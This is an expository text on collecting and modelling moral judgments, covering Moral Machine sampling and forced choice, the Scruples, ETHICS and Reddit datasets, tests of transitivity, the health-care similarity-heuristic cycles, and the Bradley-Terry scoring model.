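People found the site themselves and chose whether to take part. About 586,000 of them, a quarter of the total, filled in an optional survey. Of these, 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Respondents were also unevenly spread across countries. One country supplied 448,125, about a fifth of the total, while the smallest in the comparison supplied 101.

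The global figures therefore describe people who heard about an online game on driverless cars and chose to play it. Awad and colleagues say that this group may be close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population" most likely to adopt the cars early. A claim about humanity also needs a rule for combining countries. Giving each country equal weight makes Luxembourg count as much as China, while weighting by population lets a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues consider each option justifiable but open to criticism, and more data would not settle the choice.

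Reweighting can correct for known imbalances within a country. Suppose 70% of respondents are men, and that 60% of the men and 80% of the women spare a certain group. The raw figure is 66%, but in a population with equal numbers of men and women it would be 70%. In general, a researcher divides people into cells, such as college-educated women in their thirties with a given income, and gives each respondent in cell $c$ the weight

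$$w_c = \frac{P_c}{S_c},$$

where $P_c$ is the cell's share of the population and $S_c$ is its share of the sample.

Awad and colleagues did this for the United States, with 300 cells based on age, gender, income and education. They dropped the 20 cells that had no respondents, which represented just under 4% of the population. Reweighting barely changed the effects, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers.

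This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because reweighting assumes that people who visited the site answer like people in the same cell who did not. If visitors are unusually comfortable with machines making life-and-death decisions, giving more weight to the few older women among them will not make their answers typical of older women. The survey traits also had little influence on the answers, so adjusting for them could not have changed the results much, whether or not the sample was biased in other ways.

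The researchers also point out that the answers fit known cultural patterns. Countries that are culturally further from the United States tend to differ more from it in their Moral Machine preferences, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that the differences between countries are more than noise. It is weaker evidence about the absolute level of each country's preferences, because visitors everywhere could differ from their neighbours in the same way without changing the pattern.

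Better evidence comes from asking people who did not seek out the site. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) put simplified versions of the questions to samples that roughly matched the American and British populations in age, gender and ethnicity. When these people had to choose, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's global results. They too were self-selected, but they had joined an online survey panel, not sought out a site about driverless cars. Self-selection therefore probably did not create the main preferences in the Moral Machine data, at least in those two countries.

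### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray were mainly concerned about the forced choice. They randomly assigned 2,352 people to one of two versions of a survey about how cars should be programmed. In the first version, people had to say, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The second added the option of treating the lives of men and women equally.

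When forced to choose, 87.7% of participants chose to save women over men. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% also chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every attribute except the number of lives. Both versions asked about general policies, so the difference in answers must come from the extra option or its wording.

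The wording did affect people's answers. In their *Reply*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) noted that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. An equally accurate third option would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less appealing. Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral wording with 843 other people, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. It was still 92.6% for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

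Awad and colleagues also reported unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After judging 13 dilemmas, 585,531 users had set sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Users most often chose the midpoint for gender, fitness and social status. For species, number, age and legality, they leaned clearly towards the preferences they had shown in the dilemmas. The two sets of answers clearly conflicted only on status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equal treatment on the slider.

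The sliders are also biased. Each one started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the answers they had just given, and a user whose slider starts far from the middle may stop before reaching it. This could explain part of the disagreement about age, where Bigman and Gray found a large majority for equality but the slider data did not show one. On gender, though, results from both methods suggest that many people who save women when forced to choose do not want cars to consider gender at all. The preference for saving more lives appears with every method.

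The *Reply* argues that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided by the other attributes, and that if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. But the preference would disappear only if nearly everyone ignored age. If half of the visitors ignored it and the other half always spared the young, the younger group would be spared in 75% of the choices, which is almost exactly the observed rate. A strong average preference for the young is therefore compatible with half of the visitors wanting equal treatment.

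### Everyday conduct: Scruples, ETHICS and Reddit

The Moral Machine's dilemmas all involve strangers and fatal consequences. Other researchers have collected judgments about ordinary life, often from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters give one of five verdicts: the poster is wrong, the other person is wrong, everyone is wrong, no one is wrong, or there is too little information to judge.

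*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,766 of these stories with 626,714 verdicts. The median story has eight verdicts, though some have thousands. The researchers also took short descriptions of actions from the stories' titles and paired them at random. Five paid workers, or ten in the parts of the dataset reserved for testing, chose the less ethical action in each pair. One pair sets "putting parsley on my roommates scrambled eggs" against telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library, and all five workers chose the second as less ethical. Lourie and colleagues report 10,000 pairs, although their word counts imply more than twice as many.

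The links between these paired actions are sparse, which makes them less suitable for learning a moral ranking than they look. The researchers matched the actions at random twice, so each action appears in at most two pairs. The dataset cannot show a cycle of three, because no three actions can all be paired with each other. If A is paired with B in the first round and with C in the second, B is unavailable in the first round and C in the second, so B and C are never paired.

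The researchers also screened workers by how well they agreed with other workers. This removes careless workers, but it can also remove those with unusual moral views, which makes the remaining answers look more uniform than the population's would be.

For 20 of the pairs, Lourie and colleagues collected answers from 1,000 more people. They tried to explain the pattern of answers with a few underlying traits, on the theory that people differ in how they weigh a small number of moral concerns. The traits explained little of the pattern. They suspect that random pairing contributed to this, because the two actions are often unrelated and neither is clearly worse.

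*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents the ETHICS dataset, which has about 23,000 pairs of situations in its utilitarianism section. People judged which situation in each pair is more pleasant for the person in it, from the viewpoint of a typical American. Eating a sour apple, for example, is more pleasant than eating a laundry detergent pod. A utilitarian needs to know how pleasant situations are, but the answers do not show whether people think pleasure is what matters morally, or how to weigh one person's pleasure against another's.

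Workers wrote and ranked the situations, and seven others ranked each neighbouring pair again. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a set only if a majority agreed with every comparison in it. This filter suits a test with an answer key. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, report that most evaluations focus on whether a model can match human judgments on curated scenarios. But the filter removes the most contested cases. The pairs also come from ranked lists, which rules out cycles, so we can't learn anything about people's values from the absence of cycles.

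More recent collections from the Reddit forum are larger or keep more of the disagreement. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025), Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues studied the kinds of dilemma people bring to the forum. Their 2023 preprint covers 369,161 posts and 11 million comments, and reports that the most frequent dilemmas were about obligations within relationships, which the Moral Machine leaves out. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. It reduces each verdict to acceptable or unacceptable but records how opinion split on every post. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from early 2025 to study the verdicts of language models.

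| Dataset | Size | What people judge | Judges per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 39.61 million choices | Which of two groups a car should spare | Over 700 on average for age, under one for number |
| Scruples, stories | 32,766 stories | Who is in the wrong | Median of 8 |
| Scruples, paired actions | At least 10,000 pairs | Which action is less ethical | 5 or 10 |
| ETHICS, utilitarianism | About 23,000 pairs | Which situation is more pleasant | The writer and 7 others |
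| Yudkin's Reddit posts | 369,161 posts | Whether the author did wrong | About 30 comments on average |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset | 22,451 posts | Whether the author's conduct was acceptable | About 30 comments on average |

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a trade-off between the control of the Moral Machine and the detail and overlapping concerns of real stories. The overlap makes it hard to isolate any one consideration. Most of the stories in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) involve more than one topic, and nobody varied the topics independently.

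Reddit verdicts are also hard to turn into comparisons. If 95% of commenters condemn a petty theft and 60% condemn a decision to cut off a dying parent, the theft is not necessarily worse. The percentages measure how many people think each act is wrong, not how wrong it is. They may also come from different groups of commenters, because Reddit users choose which stories to judge, whereas Moral Machine visitors chose to play but were given dilemmas at random. Reddit users can also read other people's comments before posting their own.

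### What to record for later steps

None of the projects in the table deliberately asked the same person the same question twice. Awad and colleagues call a repeat on the Moral Machine "extremely improbable". Some must have occurred by chance, since one-against-one dilemmas about age come in only 108 versions and some people played many sessions, but these repeats come mostly from the people who played the most. Hundreds of different people did see the same pair in the Moral Machine's dilemmas about age, gender and fitness, and hundreds saw each of the 20 extra pairs in Scruples.

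A designer should therefore give every respondent an anonymous identifier and attach it to every answer. The Moral Machine's public data include one, which can help estimate how many visitors ignored age. Suppose half of them always spare the young and half ignore age. Each person sees two dilemmas about age in a session, so 62.5% of people should spare the younger group both times. If everyone instead spares the young 75% of the time, the figure should be about 56%. Both populations spare the young in 75% of answers overall, so a researcher couldn't tell them apart without identifiers.

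Respondent identifiers alone are not enough to measure noise. Someone who spares the young in one dilemma and the old in the next may have answered carelessly, or may have noticed that the younger group in the second dilemma was jaywalking. Only an exact repeat, like those in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, rules out a difference between the dilemmas as the explanation. A large survey could repeat a few pairs for a random subset of respondents without adding much to the survey.

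A dataset should also record which option appeared on the left, where the question came in the session, and anything the person had seen beforehand. The Moral Machine randomised both the sides and the sequence, and Awad and colleagues found only small differences when they split the answers by either one. After each session, visitors saw a summary comparing their choices with everyone else's, so later sessions could partly reflect a wish to fit in or stand out. Because the researchers knew which session came first, they could analyse the first sessions alone, and these gave the same preferences in the same order.

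Finally, a dataset needs a list of its missing pairs, with the reason each is missing. The 30,923 actions in Scruples could form 478 million pairs, of which people judged a small random fraction. The Moral Machine's designers ruled out comparing passengers with passengers, and ETHICS dropped pairs that people disagreed about. A model can reasonably fill random gaps using similar pairs that people did judge, but it has less to go on when a whole type of comparison is missing. Deleting disagreements makes people seem more unanimous than they are.

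## Checking whether the answers form an order: intransitive moral judgments

Scores and rankings can represent a person's answers only if those answers are transitive. A researcher can check this before fitting a model if the survey asked about complete loops of options, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. People's answers vary, which complicates the check. A cycle in the shares of people who prefer one option to another may appear even when each person has a consistent ranking.

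### How consistent people produce a majority cycle

Suppose three people vote on the rescue programmes. Ana ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, Carl ranks them B, C, A, and Dina ranks them C, A, B. Ana and Dina prefer A to B, Ana and Carl prefer B to C, and Carl and Dina prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is transitive. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and Arrow's theorem later showed that the problem is not limited to majority voting.

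One person can produce the same pattern over time. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a professor who teaches in three buildings and always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching that day. Over a term, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. On any given day, though, she ranks the three places by distance, so her ranking that day cannot contain a cycle.

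Consistent people can only produce a fairly weak cycle. Take the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". Someone with a strict transitive ranking, meaning one without ties, agrees with at most two of them, because agreeing with all three is a cycle. If everyone has such a ranking, the average person also agrees with at most two, so the pairwise shares must satisfy

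$$p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) \le 2.$$

Shares of 0.6 each add up to 1.8, which is allowed. For example, 80% of the population might be split equally between Ana's, Carl's and Dina's rankings, and the other 20% equally between the same three rankings in reverse. Shares of 0.7 each add up to 2.1, which no mixture of strict rankings can produce. Anyone whose answers form this cycle agrees with all three statements, one more than a strict ranking allows, so at least 10% of the population must have given cyclical answers.

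In a small sample, a total above 2 may still be due to chance. Nor does a total below 2 show that anyone is consistent. If half the population cycles in one direction and half in the other, no one is consistent, but all three shares are 0.5 and the total is only 1.5.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this kind of test to 107 sets of pooled answers, many from studies that had reported intransitive choices. Only 12 fell outside the limits, and only four did so by a statistically significant margin, about as many as chance alone would produce. These pooled data therefore give little reason to think people's preferences are intransitive, though they don't rule it out.

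### What different tests count as noise

Tests on individuals are more informative. If a person answers every pair once, a researcher can count the circular triads, which are the sets of three options whose answers form a cycle. With $n$ options, of which option $i$ wins $w_i$ of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i} \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

The formula works because every triad that is not circular contains exactly one option that beats the other two, so the sum counts each of these triads once. Thurstone's 19 offences make 969 triads. A student who underlined offences at random would on average make a quarter of the triads circular, or about 242.

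Even a person with transitive values will produce some circular triads by mistake, and it is hard to know how many to expect. Suppose someone with a firm ranking makes a mistake on each answer with probability $e$. A given triad is then circular with probability $e(1-e)$. If we asked this person the same pair twice, the two answers would differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is twice as high. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people changed between 6% and 20% of their answers to repeated pairs. Mistakes frequent enough to cause those changes would make 3% to 10% of triads circular even if everyone's values were transitive.

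The number of circular triads also depends heavily on which pair is reversed. Regenwetter and colleagues consider someone who ranks the numbers 0 to 101 from largest to smallest but reverses a single pair. Putting 0 above 2 creates one circular triad, while putting 0 above 101 creates 100, even though correcting one answer would restore a perfect order in either case.

Asking about each pair several times allows better tests. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. The idea is that the person has one fixed ranking and every departure from it is an error. A stricter version, the high certainty model, allows errors in no more than 10% of answers about any pair.

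The random utility test instead assumes that each answer comes from a transitive ranking, but that the ranking may change from one answer to the next, as the professor's did. The choice rates must then satisfy the same limit as the pooled shares, for every three options and in both directions. With six or more options, they must also satisfy further conditions. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) calls this the mixture model of transitive preference and lists several other names for it, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses "random utility" for a narrower model with a single fixed set of scores.

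| Test | Answers needed from each person | What counts as noise | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular triads | Every pair once | Nothing, unless the researcher assumes an error rate | Any cycle |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Every pair several times | Any answer against the person's usual choice | A cycle in the usual choices |
| High certainty model | Every pair several times | The same, up to 10% of answers | A cycle, or frequent wavering |
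| Random utility | Every pair several times | Nothing, because the ranking itself can change | Choice rates that no mixture of rankings produces |

A person can pass weak stochastic transitivity and fail the random utility test, or the reverse. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time, fails weak stochastic transitivity but passes the random utility test, because the three probabilities add up to 1.8, which is under the limit of 2. Someone who always chooses A over B and B over C, but is evenly split between A and C, passes weak stochastic transitivity but fails the random utility test, with a total of 2.5. Whether such people are "intransitive" therefore depends on whether we treat their variable answers as mistakes or as changes of mind.

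### Cycles in choices about health care

The best evidence of moral cycles comes from an experiment designed to cause them. Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018), in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, asked 82 people in London which of two groups of patients the National Health Service should treat. Each person answered 16 questions three times each, in random order. Health was scored from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), and treatment would restore each patient to 1 for the rest of a normal lifespan.

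Five of the groups formed a series:

| Patients treated | Health of each without treatment | Gain for each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.40 |
| 27 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.43 |
| 19 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 2.47 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 2.55 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 2.64 |

Each group is smaller and sicker than the one above it, and treating it produces slightly more health in total. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total, should therefore choose the lower row in any pair, and so should someone who gives extra weight to the worse off or cares only about them. No standard theory of distributive justice favours the larger, healthier group.

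Voorhoeve and colleagues suspected that many people would choose it anyway because of a shortcut called the similarity heuristic, which has three stages:

1. If one option is at least as good in both respects and better in one, choose it.
2. Otherwise, look for a respect in which the options seem similar. If they seem similar in only one, ignore it and choose the option that is better in the other.
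3. If that does not settle the matter, decide in some other way.

Neither the 48 nor the 27 are better in both respects, so the person moves to the second stage. Gains of 0.05 and 0.09 look similar but the numbers of patients do not, so the person treats the 48. Between the 27 and the 19, gains of 0.09 and 0.13 again look similar, so the person treats the 27. But between the 48 and the 19, gains of 0.05 and 0.13 may look clearly different, as do the numbers of patients. The person then reaches the third stage and, like most people in this experiment, helps those who are worse off, the 19. They have chosen the 48 over the 27, the 27 over the 19, and the 19 over the 48.

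The researchers excluded three people who repeatedly chose an option that was worse in every respect. Based on each person's usual answer across the three repeats, 59.5% of the remaining 79 people made no intransitive choices, 35.4% had cycles of the kind the heuristic predicts, and 5.1% had other cycles. Voorhoeve and colleagues argue that random slips would have produced both kinds of cycle equally often.

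That argument overlooks the possibility that slips are more common on close pairs. Someone who always means to help the sicker group, but often slips on neighbouring rows and rarely on distant ones, would mostly show the predicted kind of cycle. But such slips should still leave each person choosing the sicker group more than half the time, and 58% of people usually chose the 48 over the 27. Few of them simply wanted to help as many patients as possible, since that rule best described only about 13% of people.

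Switching between two familiar moral outlooks does not explain the cycles either. A person who wants to help the most patients on some occasions and the sickest on others would choose the 48 over the 27, the 27 over the 19 and the 48 over the 19 at the same rate, which gives no cycle. Changing rankings can produce a cycle only if the person sometimes ranks the 19 first, the 48 second and the 27 last, and it is hard to think of a moral outlook that would give that ranking.

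People's explanations also fit the heuristic. One participant who chose the 48 over the 27 wrote that "there was only 0.04 difference in severity of problem". When the options differed greatly in both respects, the same people tended to reason differently. One such question offered a choice between treating 50 patients who would each gain 0.20 and 10 patients who would each gain 0.95. Treating the 50 produces slightly more total health. Almost half of all participants (49.4%) treated the larger group when choosing between the 48 and the 27 but the smaller, sicker group here, while 5.1% did the reverse. This also counts against the idea that they were utilitarians who had trouble with the arithmetic.

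The group's preferences also formed a cycle. Majorities preferred the 48 to the 27, the 27 to the 19 and the 19 to the 48, with shares of 58%, 54% and 58%. These shares add up to only 1.71, so 79 perfectly consistent people could have produced the same majorities. The evidence of inconsistency comes from individuals' repeated answers.

The display may have made the cycles more common. It showed each patient's health before and after treatment but didn't give the size of the gain as a number, and it printed the health figures smaller than the number of patients. Voorhoeve and colleagues reply that people gave health plenty of weight in the other questions. Because they chose the options to make neighbouring gains look alike, 35.4% is not an estimate of how many people have cyclical moral views in general.

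### People whose answers do form an order

A later study by Regenwetter and others, *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, was much more reassuring. It tested the moral choices of 28 people, and everyone's answers were consistent with both weak stochastic transitivity and the random utility model. A version that severely limited the error rate performed poorly. The random utility model performed best in a statistical comparison of the models, which suggests that these people had transitive but uncertain preferences. They also differed greatly from one another.

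*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) tested many more people with a different method. It asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it is certain to win. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save soldiers on both sides. Each of 21 scenarios offered between two and seven combinations of civilian and soldier deaths, and people chose the one that felt morally right. Everyone answered all 21 scenarios twice, each time with a different description of who had wanted the war.

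These are not pairwise questions, but each choice reveals several comparisons, because the person has preferred one combination to all the others on offer. The researchers checked the choices against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which forbids contradictions among these comparisons, including those that follow by transitivity. An example with two of the scenarios shows how a contradiction arises:

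- In one scenario, a person could save 6 million soldiers and no civilians, or 2 million of each. The person saves the 6 million soldiers. They must therefore also prefer saving 6 million soldiers to saving only 2 million civilians.
- In another, the person could save 7 million soldiers and no civilians, or 2 million civilians and no soldiers. The person saves the 2 million civilians. They must therefore also prefer saving 2 million civilians to saving only 6 million soldiers.

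Both inferences assume that saving more lives of one kind is always better when the other number stays the same.

Depending on how the scenarios described the war, 71% to 78% of people never violated the axiom. Almost all simulated people who answered at random violated it, with a median of 61 violations. The median was 45 for simulated people who had no stable set of priorities but responded as real people did on average to how much had to be sacrificed to save each soldier.

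Some people could satisfy the axiom without weighing lives saved against civilians spared, because they followed a single rule. In the version where neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war, 17% always saved the most lives and 14% always spared every civilian. The people who sometimes chose a compromise are more informative because they could have violated the axiom, and between 58% and 64% of them never did. A simulated person with perfectly consistent priorities who made one random mistake had only a 39% chance of avoiding a violation.

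### How averaging can create an order

To estimate how often a person prefers one option to another, researchers must ask repeatedly, and they often combine answers to similar questions to avoid repeating exactly the same one. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows what combining answers can hide. It follows the design of the study of 28 people, using short descriptions of acts that each violate one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being.

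Wasson and colleagues put these choices to five language models. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researchers asked each model which of two acts was morally worse, told it to answer "1" or "2", and used the probabilities of those two answers as choice rates, so they didn't have to repeat any question. They presented six sets of acts, from the most to the least severe, in two orders each, which gave 12 complete choice sets per model and 60 in all.

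Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, 13 satisfied the random utility model and 8 satisfied the high certainty model. Swapping which act came first changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, the swap moved violations of physical care from the worst of the seven to the second least bad.

Then the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models now passed both weak stochastic transitivity and the random utility test, with physical care at the top of every ranking and loyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets. Gemini's average passed the random utility test, although none of its individual sets did.

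A small example shows how this is possible:

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Cycle |
| Set 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Cycle in the other direction |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | A above B above C |

Both sets of judgments fail every transitivity test, but their cycles run in opposite directions and mostly cancel when the sets are combined. The small remainder looks like a sensible ranking.

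The five models answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would give the models' choices more structure. The same point about averaging applies to the study of 28 people, which Wasson and colleagues note also combined answers across items. Its result is therefore good evidence that people's average answers about moral principles form an order, but weaker evidence that their answers to any particular set of cases do.

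### Why some studies find cycles and others do not

The experiments had people compare different things. The health-care series changes one feature in steps small enough to ignore and a second feature in steps large enough to matter. Similarity is not transitive, because a gain of 0.05 can look similar to 0.09, and 0.09 to 0.13, without 0.05 looking similar to 0.13. The acts in the study of 28 people violated different principles, so there was no single scale along which neighbouring acts could look similar. In the war scenarios, people saw up to seven combinations at once, which made the total effect of many small steps easier to see.

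Research outside ethics shows the same contrast. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 people were perfectly transitive when they compared ways of dividing a budget. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), people judged which of two documents was more relevant to a search. When they saw a difference in every pair, over 90% of triples were transitive, but only 32% were transitive when at least two of the three pairs were ties. A forced choice hides those ties and makes respondents break them with whatever shortcut they have.

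Whether someone counts as intransitive also depends on how a cycle is defined. Suppose someone in the health-care experiment chose the 48 over the 27, the 27 over the 19 and the 19 over the 48 in two out of three repeats each. Voorhoeve and colleagues would count this person as intransitive, but the three rates add up to exactly 2, so they would pass the random utility test. Some of the people with cycles in London might have counted as consistent in the study of 28.

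Cycles are hardest to detect when answers are far from decisive. With seven options there are 21 pairs and about 2.1 million possible patterns of majority choices. Only 5,040 of these, about one in 400, are transitive, so someone with strong but haphazard preferences is unlikely to pass weak stochastic transitivity by luck. But someone who tosses a coin for every answer satisfies both weak stochastic transitivity and the random utility model, because their choice rates are all 0.5. Many answers in the study of 28 were far from decisive, since the low-noise model failed.

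The war scenarios are very good at detecting random answers but less suited to detecting the similarity heuristic. They involve only two quantities, civilians and soldiers, and the combinations in each scenario lie roughly on a straight line. Economists have proved that in this situation any longer cycle includes a contradiction between two scenarios. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether people contradicted themselves across two scenarios. It could hardly have found someone whose choices are consistent between any two scenarios but form a cycle across three, as the health-care choices do.

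Other researchers have studied choices between lotteries to see whether cycles could ever be more than noise. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use the time people take to answer. People generally decide slowly when two options are close in value, which is also when noise is most likely to change the choice. If cycles came from noise, most of them should contain at least one slow decision.

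In one data set, participants' usual choices violated weak stochastic transitivity in about 20 of 95 possible cycles, and 54% of these violations consisted entirely of fast decisions. In another, their usual choices violated it in about 47 of 306 possible cycles, and 90% of the violations consisted entirely of fast decisions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also applied a stricter method, which infers the preference behind each choice without assuming any particular kind of noise, and still found a substantial number of cycles. They conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices can explain these cycles.

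Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, had already objected to how the original researchers identified intransitive people in the second data set, and reclassified them using weak stochastic transitivity and the random utility model. The method of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also relies on the assumption that fast answers are clear ones. That seems reasonable, but people also answer quickly when they use a shortcut. The most frequent cycles in the lottery data came from people who repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then reversed their preference when they compared the first and last lotteries in the chain. These cycles closely resemble the health-care cycles. A cycle of fast answers can therefore be systematic without representing anything the person would endorse on reflection.

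If so, how a question presents its options should affect how often cycles appear. Comparing gain with gain and number with number can lead people to ignore whichever looks similar. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) also reports cycles and links transitive choices to considering each option as a whole. A survey could encourage this by describing one group of patients fully before showing the other, though nobody has yet shown that this would reduce cycles in moral questions.

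### Whether moral cycles are mistakes

Some philosophers believe that moral cycles can be correct. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels describe a series of painful experiences that starts with a year of agony. Each later experience is slightly milder than the one before it but lasts much longer, and it seems worse. The series ends with a mild ache that lasts for an immense length of time, yet many people judge the year of agony to be worse than the ache. If all these judgments are right, "worse than" is not transitive. Temkin argues that we must give up either transitivity or some very strong intuitions.

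Voorhoeve and colleagues would give up some of the intuitions. Neighbouring experiences are similar in intensity and very different in duration, so people using the similarity heuristic choose by duration. The first and last experiences in the series are not similar in intensity, so the heuristic doesn't settle the choice between them. Voorhoeve had made this argument before the health-care experiment, partly in work with the economist Ken Binmore, and the experiment supports it by showing that people use the heuristic in moral choices.

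In the health-care series, the heuristic led people to choose options that every standard theory of justice rejects, so there was independent reason to distrust it. In the pain series, however, the steps are not obviously wrong. Several years of slightly milder pain is plausibly worse than one year of agony, and someone who carefully added up the suffering would agree. Only the comparison between the two ends of the series conflicts with adding up the suffering, and the heuristic plays no part in that comparison. The experiment gives us a reason to trust the steps less, but it doesn't show which step is false.

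The heuristic is also flexible enough to explain a great many judgments. Voorhoeve and colleagues discuss a survey in which most senior Canadian health professionals would rather give 20 more years of life to each of 500 cancer patients than one more year to each of 10,000. Both options add 10,000 years. If people think about each patient separately, one extra year may look similar to none, but 20 extra years do not, and the heuristic selects the 500. If they think about the number of patients and the size of the gain, the options differ in both respects and the heuristic does not select either. Voorhoeve and colleagues acknowledge this. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to measure what looks similar to people before asking them to choose.

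The economist Robin Hanson has a more general objection to Temkin. In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, he argues that moral intuitions are too unreliable to reveal a failure of transitivity, since they vary with culture, occasion and the wording of the question. We may learn roughly what is right from them, but not something so subtle and unusual. Hanson compares this to looking for alien spaceships in the clouds. If one person in a million who looks reports a spaceship, and one in a billion really sees one, we could never find out from the reports.

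Hanson's argument works well against a few odd judgments but less well against a pattern that many people share. In London, seven times as many people went round the cycle in one direction as in the other, which random noise would not produce. But people may share a bias, so their agreement alone doesn't show that their judgments are right.

The usual argument that cycles are irrational is the money pump. Suppose an agency prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is currently funding A. It would pay a small fee to switch to C, another to switch to B, and a third to switch back to A. It would then be funding A again, but with less money. A defender of cycles can answer that an agency that foresaw the whole sequence could refuse the first trade. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

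The small improvement argument depends on transitivity, although it seems to be about something else. People use it to conclude from Ben's answers that the two programmes he could not rank were not equally good. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that if we insist that one of any two options must be better or the two must be equal, we can reverse the argument and conclude from the same answers that transitivity fails. A researcher cannot tell from Ben's answers which assumption to drop, and so needs some other reason to keep transitivity.

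If a cycle is a mistake, correcting it brings the data closer to what the person values. If it is not, any score fitted to the answers has to contradict at least one judgment that the person would stand by. Treating an outcome as a different outcome in each comparison would remove the cycle, but it would also remove the link between one answer and the next. A better first step is to show the person all three options together, point out the cycle, and ask whether they want to change an answer. People may well revise a choice when they see that gains of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.13 add up to a real difference, but they may keep all their answers after thinking about the year of agony and the endless ache. In that case, the researcher has found a moral view that cannot be expressed as a ranking.

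## Fitting scores to the comparisons: the Bradley-Terry model and its limits

Most researchers turn the answers into one score per option, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it to rank chess players in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The model can predict answers to pairs nobody has asked about, but only by assuming that the answers to different pairs fit together in a particular way. If they don't, the model still produces scores, but those scores can depend on which pairs the researcher asked about most often.

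### The formula and the fit

If option $i$ has score $s_i$ and option $j$ has score $s_j$, the model says that a person chooses $i$ with probability

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \ln\frac{p(i,j)}{1-p(i,j)} = s_i - s_j.$$

The left side of the second equation is the log-odds. If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Thurstone's model works the same way but uses a bell curve instead of this formula. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results.

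To fit the scores, let $w_{ij}$ be the number of answers that favour $i$ over $j$. The researcher looks for the scores that maximize the log-likelihood,

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \ln p(i,j).$$

A computer tries different scores and keeps the ones that make people's answers most probable. With those scores, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Given how often each pair came up, the scores depend only on each option's total wins, not on which opponents it beat.

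Suppose 75% of people prefer Programme A to Programme B, and 75% prefer B to Programme C. The odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, so each score gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The gap between A and C must then be $2\ln 3 = \ln 9$, which means odds of 9 to 1. The model therefore predicts that 90% of people prefer A to C, even if nobody has been asked to compare the two.

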